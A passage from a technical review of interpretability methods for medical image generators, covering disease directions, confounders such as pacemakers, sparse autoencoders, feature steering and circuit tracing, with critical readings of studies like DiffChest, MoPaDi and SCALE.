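| Difference of means | Labelled latents | Yes | Includes everything that differs between the groups |
| Linear probe or concept activation vector | Labelled latents | Yes | Favours what separates the groups, which may not be what the disease changes |
| Classifier gradient (latent shift) | A classifier and a decoder | Usually no | Follows the classifier's errors and shortcuts |
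| Unsupervised search | Unlabelled images and someone to name the results | Depends on the method | Tends to find large, common variations rather than disease |

### How half a pacemaker gets into the direction

Suppose a latent has two coordinates, one for lesions and one for a pacemaker. Disease raises the lesion coordinate from 0 to 1. The pacemaker coordinate is 1 for patients with a pacemaker and 0 for the rest. In the training data, 60% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones have a pacemaker.

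The diseased average is (1, 0.6) and the healthy average is (0, 0.1), so the difference of means is (1, 0.5). Adding it to a healthy patient without a pacemaker moves them from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), which represents a lesion and half a pacemaker. No real patient has half a pacemaker, so the decoder might draw a faint one, a complete one or none. Adding the difference twice raises the pacemaker coordinate to 1, which represents a complete pacemaker.

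The solution is to compare diseased and healthy patients separately among those with a pacemaker and those without one. Among patients with a pacemaker, the diseased average is (1, 1) and the healthy average is (0, 1). Among those without one, the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 0) in both groups.

A probe can give a worse disease direction than the difference of means. Suppose the lesion coordinate is noisy, with variance 1 in each group. The best probe then gives it a weight of 1 and gives the pacemaker coordinate a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.1/0.9), or about 2.6. An edit along these weights that raises the lesion coordinate by 1 would also raise the pacemaker coordinate by about 2.6. If the researcher selects patients so that pacemakers are equally common in both groups, the pacemaker's weight becomes zero.

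Haas and colleagues propose a different correction, which subtracts the unwanted direction v₂ from the wanted direction v₁:

v = v₁ − (v₁·v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

They tested the correction on faces by measuring the changes with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a description. The original direction for glasses changed the score for glasses by 0.32, but also changed the scores for age by 0.68 and gender by 0.66. After the correction, these changes were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.07. However, the effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

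This correction can fail when v₂ is confounded too. If half the patients are diseased, 86% of pacemaker wearers and 31% of the others have the disease, so the difference of means for pacemakers is about (0.55, 1). Removing it from (1, 0.5) leaves (0.56, −0.31), and an edit along this direction would partly erase any pacemaker in the image. The correction works only if the researcher first estimates the pacemaker direction separately within the diseased and healthy groups.

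Comparing patients within groups reduces precision only slightly in this example. For 250 patients per class and a latent number with standard deviation 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.089 without grouping and about 0.105 with it, if the researcher weights the two pacemaker groups by their precision. Missing labels are a bigger obstacle, since researchers can't match patients on a confounder that nobody recorded. Matching on the wrong variable also does harm. If fluid is part of the disease, comparing only patients with equal amounts of fluid removes fluid from the direction.

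### Concept vectors on chest X-rays

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, tested concept activation vectors on chest X-rays from the NIH and CheXpert collections. They took an existing autoencoder, trained only to reconstruct X-rays, and trained linear classifiers on its latents, each using 250 images with a finding and 250 without. They then added the resulting vector to the latent of an X-ray, decoded it and mapped the pixels that changed.

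They checked whether different samples of patients gave the same vector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, vectors from different NIH batches had an average similarity of 0.27, and single vectors from each of the two collections had a similarity of 0.10. The 0.27 may be too high, because its spread is so wide that the average may include each vector's perfect match with itself. Averaging several vectors per collection raised the similarity between collections to 0.41, an angle of about 66 degrees. Random vectors had a similarity close to 0.

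The two collections therefore share part of a direction for atelectasis, but the shared part may not represent the disease itself. If patients with atelectasis in both collections are older or have more tubes than patients without it, those differences would also make the vectors similar.

Maksudov and colleagues then compared the change maps with boxes drawn around the findings. The score is the area that the map and the box have in common divided by the area that either covers, so 1 is a perfect match:

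| Finding | Latent shift | Average NIH concept vector | Average CheXpert concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.286 | 0.363 | 0.219 |
| Effusion | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Atelectasis | 0.096 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 | not tested |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.0004 | not tested |

The concept vectors failed for effusion, atelectasis, masses and nodules, and often produced no meaningful change for the smaller findings. The averaged NIH vector beat latent shift on cardiomegaly, although Maksudov and colleagues describe their method as worse overall. The cardiomegaly result could be misleading, because the heart is in nearly the same place in every X-ray. An edit that changed the middle of every chest could overlap fairly well with the boxes without realistically enlarging the heart.

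Maksudov and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because the autoencoder reconstructs small features poorly and because small findings appear in different parts of the lung. For example, if half the patients have a nodule in the left lung, at (1, 0), and half have one in the right, at (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5). Adding this puts half a nodule in each lung, which no patient in the data has. A per-patient gradient avoids the averaging, which may be why latent shift did better on four of the five findings.

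### The confounders that DiffChest exposed

*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining* (Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, 2023) describes DiffChest, a diffusion autoencoder for chest X-rays built partly to find confounders. Han and colleagues trained it on 497,215 X-rays without labels, then fitted a logistic regression classifier to the 512-number latents of 18,489 X-rays that clinicians had labelled. On 7,943 test X-rays, the classifier reached an average AUC of 0.791 over 73 findings. To add a disease to an X-ray, they moved its latent along the classifier's gradient and generated a new X-ray from the result.

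A radiologist with twelve years of experience examined X-rays that had been edited to add a disease. Besides the intended disease, the edits had added catheters, drainage tubes, medical device wiring and the wires that hold a breastbone together after surgery. Some had also added a second condition, such as lung congestion alongside an enlarged heart. Drains are a well-known problem for classifiers of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A classifier that relies on the drain may miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

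Three radiologists then looked for the same confounders in real X-rays. They found at least one sign of treatment in 24 of 30 X-rays with heart insufficiency, 12 of 30 with pleural effusion, 5 of 30 with pneumothorax and 4 of 30 with cardiomegaly. They agreed well on these signs, with kappa values between 0.73 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less on accompanying conditions, with kappa between 0.36 and 0.77 in the groups of 30.

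This shows that the generator did not invent the tubes and wires. Han and colleagues also take it as proof that DiffChest can identify confounders in the data, but a confounder must be more common with the disease than without it, and the reported counts cover only X-rays with the listed findings. In the pacemaker example, this is like knowing the 60% but not the 10%. The radiologists also searched only for confounders that DiffChest had already revealed, so the study cannot show how many the model missed.

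### Tissue, stain and morphology in MoPaDi

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, applied the same design to microscope images of stained tissue. Their program, MoPaDi, also has latents of 512 numbers. It edits small square tiles cut from a slide, using

ẑ = z + α · 512 · d

When every tile has its own label, the disease direction d is the weight vector of a logistic regression. When only the patient has a label, a nonlinear classifier combines many tiles, and d is the gradient of its score for the chosen tile.

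The test closest to healthy-to-diseased editing turned image tiles of normal colon lining into tumour, and the reverse. Three pathologists and a trainee reviewed 30 series of these images. As normal tissue became tumour, they saw mucus-producing goblet cells disappear and abnormal nuclei and disorganised growth appear, all recognised features of the cancer.

Counts of cell types showed a difference that might be hard to see by eye. The share of epithelial cells, from which these tumours arise, was 1.57 percentage points higher in 741 edited tiles than in 1,233 real tumour tiles. The share of connective tissue cells was 1.27 points lower. Žigutytė and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the abundance of epithelial cells as a key feature of tumours. The difference could also mean that the edits went too far and made the tissue more tumour-like than real tumours.

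Another test concerned microsatellite instability, a pattern of DNA errors found in some bowel cancers. The classifier was moderately good, with an AUC of 0.73 in the original collection and 0.67 in another with differently preserved tissue. Edits towards high instability made the glands disappear and added immune cells, as pathologists would expect. Many edits also changed the colour of the tissue, reflecting differences between the centres that supplied the slides. If high instability is more common at some centres than others, colour is a confounder, like the pacemaker.

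Žigutytė and colleagues therefore measured how much of the change in the classifier's score came from colour. For each pair of original and edited tiles, they made two hybrids: one with the original tissue and the edited colours, and one with the edited tissue and the original colours. With f for the score, the contributions are

- colour = ½[f(colour hybrid) − f(original) + f(edited) − f(tissue hybrid)]
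- tissue = ½[f(tissue hybrid) − f(original) + f(edited) − f(colour hybrid)]

Suppose the scores are −4 for the original, −3 for the colour hybrid, 3 for the tissue hybrid and 5 for the fully edited tile. Colour then contributes 1.5 and tissue 7.5, which add up to the total change of 9. In the real data, edits towards high instability raised the score by a median of 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from tissue and 1.1 from colour. Tissue contributed more than colour in all 108 patients. The software that transfers colours doesn't separate them perfectly from tissue structure, so Žigutytė and colleagues call the split approximate.

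The edits also shifted the predictions of three other classifiers, built on different pretrained networks, in the intended direction. This makes it less likely that the edits exploited a quirk of one classifier. But all three were trained on the same slides as the original classifier, so they could share its confounders.

Edits can also change the classifier's prediction without producing the right tissue. In breast cancer, about 97% of edits at the highest strength made the classifier predict the opposite type. Yet lobular tumours edited to look ductal still had more connective tissue and fewer epithelial cells than real ductal tumours.

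### When one straight direction is not enough

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, measured how much the useful directions differ between images. They edited the noisy image x_t but judged each step by its effect on h-space. If J is the Jacobian of the map from x_t to h, a small step v moves h by Jv, so they defined the length of v through

‖v‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

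This definition is called a pullback metric. Suppose there are two inputs and J = diag(3, 0.5). A step of size 1 moves h by 3 in the first input and by 0.5 in the second, so the network is six times as sensitive to the first. For each image and noise level, Park and colleagues looked for the steps that moved h the most.

These steps changed coarse features such as age or species at the highest noise level, and details such as nose colour or facial expression at 60% of the way to full noise. Park and colleagues compared 15 images and found that their directions became less alike as the noise decreased. A direction taken from one image worked on others at the highest noise level but gave poor results at the 60% level.

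If medical models behave the same way, a single direction shared across patients should work better for an enlarged heart than for a small nodule, because small details form at the noise levels where patients' directions differ most. Maksudov and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although their autoencoder has no denoising steps. Park and colleagues' geometric analysis also can't confirm that h-space is linear, because they assumed, based on Kwon and colleagues' work, that straight-line distance is meaningful there.

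Directions found without labels could still be confounded. One direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the lack of bearded women in the training data. In Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts, some edits changed the image abruptly rather than gradually.

Curvature is one possible cause of such jumps. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) argues that straight edits often fall short because real data are skewed and varied, and develops curved paths for diffusion models. Suppose healthy scans lie near (1, 0), severe cases near (0, 1) and mild cases on the circular arc between them, near (0.71, 0.71). The straight line from healthy to severe passes through (0.5, 0.5), where there are no scans. The decoder had no training examples there, so the halfway image may not look like mild disease. Researchers can check for this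 by measuring lesions at several edit strengths and comparing the intermediate images with real mild cases.

The same d can add a clear lesion to one patient's scan and nothing to another's. An average over patients hides this, so it helps to plot the effect for each test patient and to estimate d separately for men and women or for different age groups. If the estimates point in clearly different directions even with plenty of data, no single vector describes the disease.

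Overshooting means moving a latent beyond the range of real patients. Suppose diseased patients have an average position of 1 along d, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A healthy patient's latent that starts at 0.2 and moves by 3 ends at 3.2, which is 4.4 standard deviations beyond the diseased average. The classifier may give the resulting image an even higher probability of disease, although it resembles no patient. In MoPaDi, Žigutytė and colleagues raised the strengths until most edited images changed class, then used the same values for every tile. Tiles that crossed the boundary at a lower strength therefore moved further than they needed to.

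### What a working direction proves

If adding d makes lesions appear in images of patients whose data were not used to estimate it, the decoder responds to d. This is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, but it does not show that the network represents d as a single feature. Suppose one part of the decoder draws cloudy lung in response to z₁ and a separate part draws fluid in response to z₂. Adding d = (1, 1) produces both signs, which together look like one disease. The direction d combines them because the researcher's labels grouped them, and the network need not represent the combination.

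It also doesn't show that d is the only direction that works. If the decoder ignores a third coordinate, the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) give identical images. When Žigutytė and colleagues used MoPaDi to turn images of one type of liver cancer into another, the weights of a linear classifier and the gradients of a nonlinear one produced similar edits.

Changing a classifier's answer proves even less. For a linear classifier with weights w, half of all directions raise the score, because they are at less than 90 degrees to w. In a latent of 512 numbers, a step in a random one of these directions typically has to be about 30 times as long as a step along w to raise the score by the same amount. Researchers should therefore compare d with random directions of equal length. When Haas and colleagues did this in h-space, random directions barely changed the faces at the strength where the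 main directions had clear effects, and at higher strengths the random directions only degraded the image.

Researchers can remove d to test whether there is also disease information outside it. They set every scan's position along d to the same value, train a new probe on the altered latents and test it on new patients. If the new probe still detects the disease, other directions contain information about it, and a sparse autoencoder may help to separate those directions. Researchers can also decode diseased scans after removing d. If the lesions remain, the decoder is getting the information from another direction or, in a diffusion autoencoder, from the noise x_T.

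## Breaking internal activations into separate features

A disease direction combines everything that separates the labelled groups, even if the network represents cloudy lung and fluid separately. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, without using disease labels. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for. They developed the method mainly on language models and have since applied it to image generators.

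### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron often doesn't correspond to one concept, such as microaneurysms or age. The usual explanation is superposition. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time.

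Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three things. It can use three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

- lesion: (1, 0)
- pacemaker: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rib fracture: (−0.5, −0.87)

A value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean a pacemaker or a fracture. A later layer can still distinguish a lesion, a pacemaker and a fracture by taking the dot product of the activation with each feature's direction and ignoring negative results. For a lesion alone, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the lesion remains. A pacemaker and a fracture together give the activation (−1, 0) and the results −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so both show up at half strength. If all three occur together, the activation is (0, 0) and the layer can't detect any of them. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, and an SAE relies on the same condition to find them.

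### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that receives an activation x and tries to reproduce it:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input, whereas z has more numbers than x, often several times as many. What keeps the SAE from simply copying x is a penalty on using many features:

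loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · average of ‖z‖₁

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If an activation consists of one feature at strength 1, and the feature's direction has length 1, the SAE minimizes (1 − z)² + λz, so z = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Instead of the penalty, many researchers use TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero, so they can choose the number of active features directly.

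#### Naming the features

To name a feature, researchers collect the images in which it is most active and look for what those images share. With tens of thousands of features, they leave most of this work to software. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to describe what the most active areas shared and then to judge whether individual images fitted the description. SAE features generally scored better than neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. Shabalin and colleagues warn that the procedure may pick up simple properties such as colour.

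Tinaz and colleagues named features by matching them to outlined objects in images, rather than by using language models, which can describe objects that are not there. They generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other programs to outline the objects. A feature got an object's name if the overlap between the area where it was active and the area inside the object's outline was more than half of their combined area. For scans, this method would require outlines of known lesions, and it would not name features that correspond to signs of disease nobody has described.

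Naming a feature based only on the images that activate it most strongly can also be misleading. A feature that responds most strongly to large pleural effusions might respond weakly to any white area at the bottom of the chest. Looking at images that activate it moderately or weakly would reveal this.

#### Steering with a feature

The name of a feature rests on a correlation. To test whether the feature affects the image, researchers add its direction f to the activation while the network is running:

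x′ = x + βf

They can do this across the whole image or in only part of it. Tinaz and colleagues add f to the original activation instead of decoding an edited z, because the SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly and its errors would also affect the image.

Guidance complicates steering in diffusion models. The guided prediction is w·ε_c + (1 − w)·ε_∅, where w is the guidance strength, ε_c is the prediction made with the label or prompt, and ε_∅ is the prediction made with a blank one. If steering shifts a prediction by δ, steering both predictions shifts the guided one by wδ + (1 − w)δ = δ, whatever the value of w. Steering only ε_c shifts it by wδ, and steering the two in opposite directions shifts it by (2w − 1)δ. With w = 3, these shifts are δ, 3δ and 5δ. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) steer the two predictions in opposite directions when the model uses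 guidance. A researcher who steered both predictions of a medical model in the same direction could wrongly conclude that a feature has little effect.

### What SAEs have found in general image generators

Surkov and colleagues describe their work as the first investigation of SAEs for interpretability in text-to-image diffusion models. They chose SDXL Turbo, which can make an image in a single step, so they did not have to follow features through many steps. Eleven blocks in its U-Net bring in information from the text prompt. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on what four of these blocks add to the activations at each position of a 16 by 16 grid. They used 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million training examples per block.

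Surkov and colleagues tested the features by generating two images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the animal was a pig or a bunny. They then replaced some bunny features in the second image with pig features from the first. This gave finer control than transferring neurons or whole activations. One block had the most effect on adding, removing and changing objects, and another on colour, background and style. But they checked by hand that the images and object outlines were suitable, and kept only 20 to 47 of the 50 examples in each category, so the results describe favourable cases.

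The same features also worked when SDXL Turbo used four steps, and even in SDXL, the model it was derived from, which uses more steps. This suggests that an SAE might be reusable on a related medical model, though SDXL and SDXL Turbo are unusually similar.

#### When the layout and the details become fixed

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they ran for 50 steps. From the features active in the very first step, they predicted where each object in the prompt would appear. The predicted and actual areas had an overlap score of about 0.26, where 1 is perfect overlap, even though the model's own estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable yet. The predictions improved until about halfway through denoising and then levelled off.

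A score of 0.26 means a rough location, not an outline. Some of the overlap may also come from habits of composition, since the main object in a picture is often near the middle. The steering experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the outcome:

| Stage of denoising | Steering meant to move an object | Steering meant to change the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object appears in the chosen quarter of the image | The layout changes, but the style does not appear |
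| Middle | The layout stays, with distortions or a local change of object | The style changes and the layout stays |
| Final | Only small local details change | Only fine texture changes |

In one middle-stage example, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left, where there was a teacup. The book stayed where it was, and the teacup turned into a second book.

The main examples cover three objects (a bee, a book and a dog) and three styles. Early steering also needed a large β. Tinaz and colleagues attribute this partly to the U-Net's direct connections, which bypass the steered layer.

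If medical models follow the same order, the noise level at which an edit starts would limit what the edit can change, as the Gaussian example suggested for the retina program. None of the studies described here tests this with SAE features from a medical generator.

#### Diffusion transformers

*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs to PixArt-α, a generator that uses transformer layers instead of a U-Net. Activations are very different when the image is mostly noise than when it is nearly clean, so *TIDE* gave the SAE the time step, which it uses to scale and shift its input. On validation images from a different source, this modestly reduced the mean squared error, from 0.0123 to 0.0102, but the error was still more than three times as large as on the training images. An SAE trained on scans from one hospital might also do worse on scans from another.

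Huang and colleagues found features for shadows, for near and far parts of a scene, and for details such as windows and an eagle's beak. The active features changed abruptly at the step where contours appeared, which agrees with the order that Tinaz and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues suggest medical image editing as an application but did not test it, and they acknowledge that their edits are not yet as good as those of specialised methods.

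### What an SAE can miss

An SAE learns whatever helps it reproduce activations, which may not be what a doctor cares about. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the general point that the reconstruction loss determines what the features represent. Suppose a lesion adds a direction of strength 1 to the activations at one position in 1,000, while ordinary lung texture adds one of strength 0.5 at half of all positions. Leaving out the lesion raises the average squared error by 0.001 and leaving out the texture raises it by 0.125, so an SAE with room for only one of them would learn the texture. Training on extra diseased scans would help, but the features would then depend on which scans the researcher added.

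Many features may also end up unused. When Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on the generator FLUX.1 without rescaling the activations, more than 99% of the features were "dead", or almost never active. Most of the variation in the activations lay along a few dozen directions, and the SAE mostly learned to reconstruct those. Rescaling the activations reduced the share of dead features to below 30%. Even without rescaling, the SAE could explain over 60% of the variance, so a good reconstruction score does not show that an SAE has found many distinct features.

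Steering in FLUX.1 worked only when the prompt suited the feature. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that later layers can make little use of a feature unrelated to what earlier layers have set up. Adding a lesion feature might therefore not change a healthy scan, even if the network uses that feature whenever the disease label is on. Subtracting features removed only small details, so failure to erase a lesion this way would be weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

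Features found in one trained model may not exist in another. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion autoencoder 25 times on pictures of simple 3D shapes. DiffChest and MoPaDi use the same type of model. The runs reached similar image quality, but some separated properties of the scene in the latent representation much better than others. In runs that separated them poorly, reconstruction improved early, and Rasal and colleagues suspect that the direct connections in the U-Net made the latent representation less necessary. Blocking those connections improved the separation but made the images much worse.

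These experiments used a small model, with three million parameters in its U-Net, and no medical images. Still, they show that researchers cannot judge a model's latent representation from the quality of its images. Before relying on a feature, researchers should check whether SAEs trained on other runs of the generator contain a feature that is active in the same scans and has the same effect.

### Tracing circuits

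Features show what the network represents at one point. Claims about the network's computation require a circuit study, which examines how earlier features produce later ones.

Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, trained models to generate faces of 64 by 64 pixels, some models on artificial faces and others on photographs. He switched off groups of layers and measured how much the denoising error grew. Switching off the middle layers raised the error from 0.0246 to 0.0624, an increase of about 154%, while switching off the early encoder layers raised it by about 24%.

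This shows that the middle layers matter for denoising, but not that they contain a circuit for any particular part of a face, because switching off a whole group damages everything that passes through it. Roy also names individual attention heads (parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) after jobs such as "edge detection", based on how widely they spread their attention. He did not switch off single heads, which he acknowledges would be necessary to support causal claims about them. The reported difference in circuit complexity between artificial and real faces is tiny, 0.114 against 0.116. The largest effect of switching off layers is given as 128.3% in the abstract but 153.8% in the results.

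*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) provides much better evidence. It replaces the SAE with a transcoder. An SAE reproduces an activation from itself, while a transcoder takes the input of an MLP, one of the network's nonlinear sublayers, and predicts the MLP's output through a few active features. Researchers can therefore use the transcoder in place of the MLP and follow a feature through it.

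They traced features in FLUX.1 as follows:

1. Train a transcoder for each MLP they want to study, for both the image part and the text part of the network.
2. Run one prompt and choose a target feature at one layer, position and denoising step.
3. Hold the attention weights and the scaling factors at the values they took in this run. The rest of the calculation then becomes a sum.
4. Compute how much each earlier feature contributed to the target.
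5. Repeat this for the strongest contributors and remove weak connections to get a readable graph.
6. Change the features in the graph while the model generates an image, and check the effect.

A feature contributes its activity multiplied by the strength of its path to the target. For example, a feature with activity 2 and path strength 0.6 contributes 1.2, and one with activity 1 and path strength −0.3 contributes −0.3. If the original inputs and the transcoder's errors add 0.1, the total is 1.0. Adding a constant to this total gives exactly the target's value before ReLU. A graph takes up to 1,000 such calculations, or about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

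In one test, Mazur and colleagues tried to correct a colour prior, the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the prior more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. This comparison gives some evidence of specificity, which Roy's test lacks. People judged the images without knowing which had been altered. Five of the ten experiments had three judges, who agreed well (kappa between 0.71 and 0.80), and the other five had one.

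Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept each graph that led to a testable hypothesis, even if the test later failed. This reduces the risk of reporting only successes. But the transcoders in these case studies cover only 16 of the 57 blocks in FLUX.1, and each graph explains one feature at one step rather than a finished image.

Holding attention fixed is a more serious limitation for medical work. The graph can show that information moved from a vessel to a nearby point where a microaneurysm appeared, but not how the network computed which positions should exchange information. That calculation may determine where lesions go.

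### Medical networks that researchers have taken apart

In medicine, researchers have applied SAEs to several kinds of network that read images.

The simplest case is an image encoder, whose output is called an embedding. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the embeddings of general-purpose medical encoders. In their best results, the SAEs explained 94% of the variation in the embeddings, and ten features retained 87.8% of the performance on downstream tasks. Typical results will be lower. A language model could also describe what specific features stood for. These findings concern information that helps to tell images apart, and a generator needs much more than that to generate an image.

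Other work applies SAEs to models that produce text. *An X-ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), cited by Huang and colleagues, used them to generate radiology reports. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines why MedGemma, a model that answers questions about medical images, can change its answer when someone rephrases the question. It uses an SAE trained on a general language model and applies it to the layer whose activations best predicted such changes. About 77 of some 16,000 features are active for each piece of text, and the SAE leaves 0.54% of the variance unexplained. This approach is useful for studying the model's answers, but we can learn little from it about how a network would draw a lesion.

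Segmentation models, which outline tumours and organs, are closer to image generators because they have to locate things. *Med-SegLens* (2026) reports several SAE features for each type of tumour tissue in two such models for brain MRI, a U-Net and a transformer. These features corresponded to differences in the tumour's location, size and depth in the brain, and in whether it was compact or diffuse. If a generator represents tumours this way, a single disease direction would average over all these features, much as it averages over nodules in the left and right lung.

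### SCALE: turning normal tissue into tumour with SAE features

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using an SAE for healthy-to-diseased editing. It edits microscope slides of stained tissue to explain classifiers that diagnose cancer. A slide is too large to process at once, so the method cuts it into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. An existing encoder, UNI2-h, turns each tile into an embedding of 1,536 numbers.

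A sparse autoencoder trained on embeddings of 141.1 million tiles expands each embedding from 1,536 numbers into 12,288 features. The tiles came from 10,484 slides and 8,641 patients, covering 32 cancer collections. Nobody labelled the tiles for training, but many features correspond to recognisable tissue, such as muscle fibres, cells filled with small bubbles and a typical arrangement of liver cells.

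#### How the edit works

The classifier gives each tile a weight and bases its prediction on the weighted average of the tile embeddings. To turn normal colon into tumour, Qin and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. For every SAE feature, compute its weighted average activity in tumour slides and in normal slides, and choose the feature with the largest increase.
2. Find the ten training tiles in which this feature is most active, and average their complete SAE codes. The result is the prototype p, which also includes every other feature present in those tiles.
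3. Take the tiles to which the classifier gives the most weight, and move their embeddings towards the prototype.
4. Have a separate diffusion model, trained to draw tissue from embeddings, redraw those tiles.
5. Encode the new tiles and run the classifier again.

Step 1 takes a difference of means over SAE features, so confounders can affect it just as they affect a disease direction. Qin and colleagues report that standardising the colours made no meaningful difference. This makes staining a less likely problem but does not rule out other differences between hospitals.

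Step 3 uses two formulas:

z′ = (1 − s)·z + s·p

x′ = (1 − β)·x + β·(W_dec z′ + b_dec)

Here x is the tile's embedding and z its SAE code. The usual settings are s = 0.9 and β = 0.1. If the SAE reproduced embeddings perfectly, the two formulas would combine into

x′ = x + sβ·(x_p − x)

where x_p is the decoded prototype. The edit moves the embedding 9% of the way towards x_p. If one number is 2 in the original tile and 12 in the prototype, it becomes 2.9.

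Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, x_p is the average of the SAE's reconstructions of the ten tiles. Moving the embedding 9% of the way towards the average embedding of those tiles would therefore make nearly the same edit. In effect, the SAE is used to select the ten tiles, and the edit itself hardly depends on the separate features.

The diffusion model generates a window of four by four tiles at a time. To cover larger areas, SCALE moves this window across the slide in overlapping steps, fully replacing only the four central tiles and blending the surrounding ones. Starting each window from the result of the previous one, rather than from the original slide, reduced the extra colour jump at window borders from 18.92 to 3.70 on a scale of 0 to 255.

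#### Why one feature was not enough

Qin and colleagues also tried steering a single SAE feature. This often caused unintended changes or visible artefacts, whereas the prototype gave more coherent tissue.

A likely reason is that features occur together in real tissue. Suppose the feature for crowded glands has strength 6 in tumour tiles and the feature for dark nuclei has strength 4, while both are 0 in normal tiles. Raising only the first feature in a normal tile gives (6, 0), a combination that may never have occurred in the diffusion model's training data. Moving the tile towards the tumour prototype, (6, 4), raises both features in proportion.

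But the prototype also contains whatever else the ten tiles share. If seven of them came from one hospital, or from patients of similar age, the edit could add traces of that as well. SAEs are meant to separate such properties, but the prototype recombines them, so its success is not evidence that the chosen feature is a self-contained representation of disease. A useful check would be to build several prototypes from different patients and see which changes they share.

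#### How much tissue had to change

Qin and colleagues tested nine kinds of edit on 134 slides held out from training. They edited the tiles with the most weight first and measured the predicted probability of the target class as they edited more tiles. Some edits concern human papillomavirus (HPV), which is associated with a different appearance in head and neck cancer, and others concern Gleason patterns, which describe how disordered the glands are in prostate cancer.

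| Edit | Share of tiles edited | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, Gleason pattern 4 to 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | about 6% | close to 1 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | about 25% | close to 1 |
| Breast and lung, normal to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | 50% | close to 1 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

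A small share of the tiles can have a large share of the weight in the classifier's prediction, so the 1% and 6% figures are less alarming than they look. Suppose a slide has 1,000 tiles and the classifier gives each of the top ten 5% of the total weight. These ten tiles are 1% of the slide but account for half of the weighted average used for the prediction. The classifier recomputes the weights after the edit, so tiles that now look like tumour may get even more weight.

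Flipping after a few tiles can also be correct. A pathologist would diagnose cancer from a small tumour in an otherwise normal slide, so a classifier of normal and tumour slides should respond to one. The prostate result is harder to interpret because those slides already contained cancer. The curve does not show whether a small area of pattern 5 is enough for the classifier or whether the classifier separates patterns 4 and 5 poorly.

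The measurements are partly circular because the classifier, the SAE and the diffusion model all use UNI2-h embeddings. The diffusion model could draw subtle patterns that UNI2-h picks up as tumour but a person would not notice. Žigutytė and colleagues partly addressed this in MoPaDi by testing classifiers built on other encoders, and the same test would strengthen SCALE's results.

#### What the pathologists saw

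Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases without knowing which method had produced which image. Two looked at each case, giving 60 assessments per question. In 55 of the 60, the pathologist rated the image from SCALE as more plausible than both alternatives, single-feature steering and independently generated windows. In 58, the pathologist judged that the edited image fitted the target class better than the original did.

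The first result is less impressive because one alternative often had artefacts and the other had visible seams. The second is good evidence that the edits add visible signs of the intended class, and it does not depend on UNI2-h. Neither question required pathologists to compare the edited images with real tissue of the target class or to list unintended changes. The cases covered only colon cancer, prostate cancer and HPV status, so they provide no evidence for the kidney, breast or lung edits.

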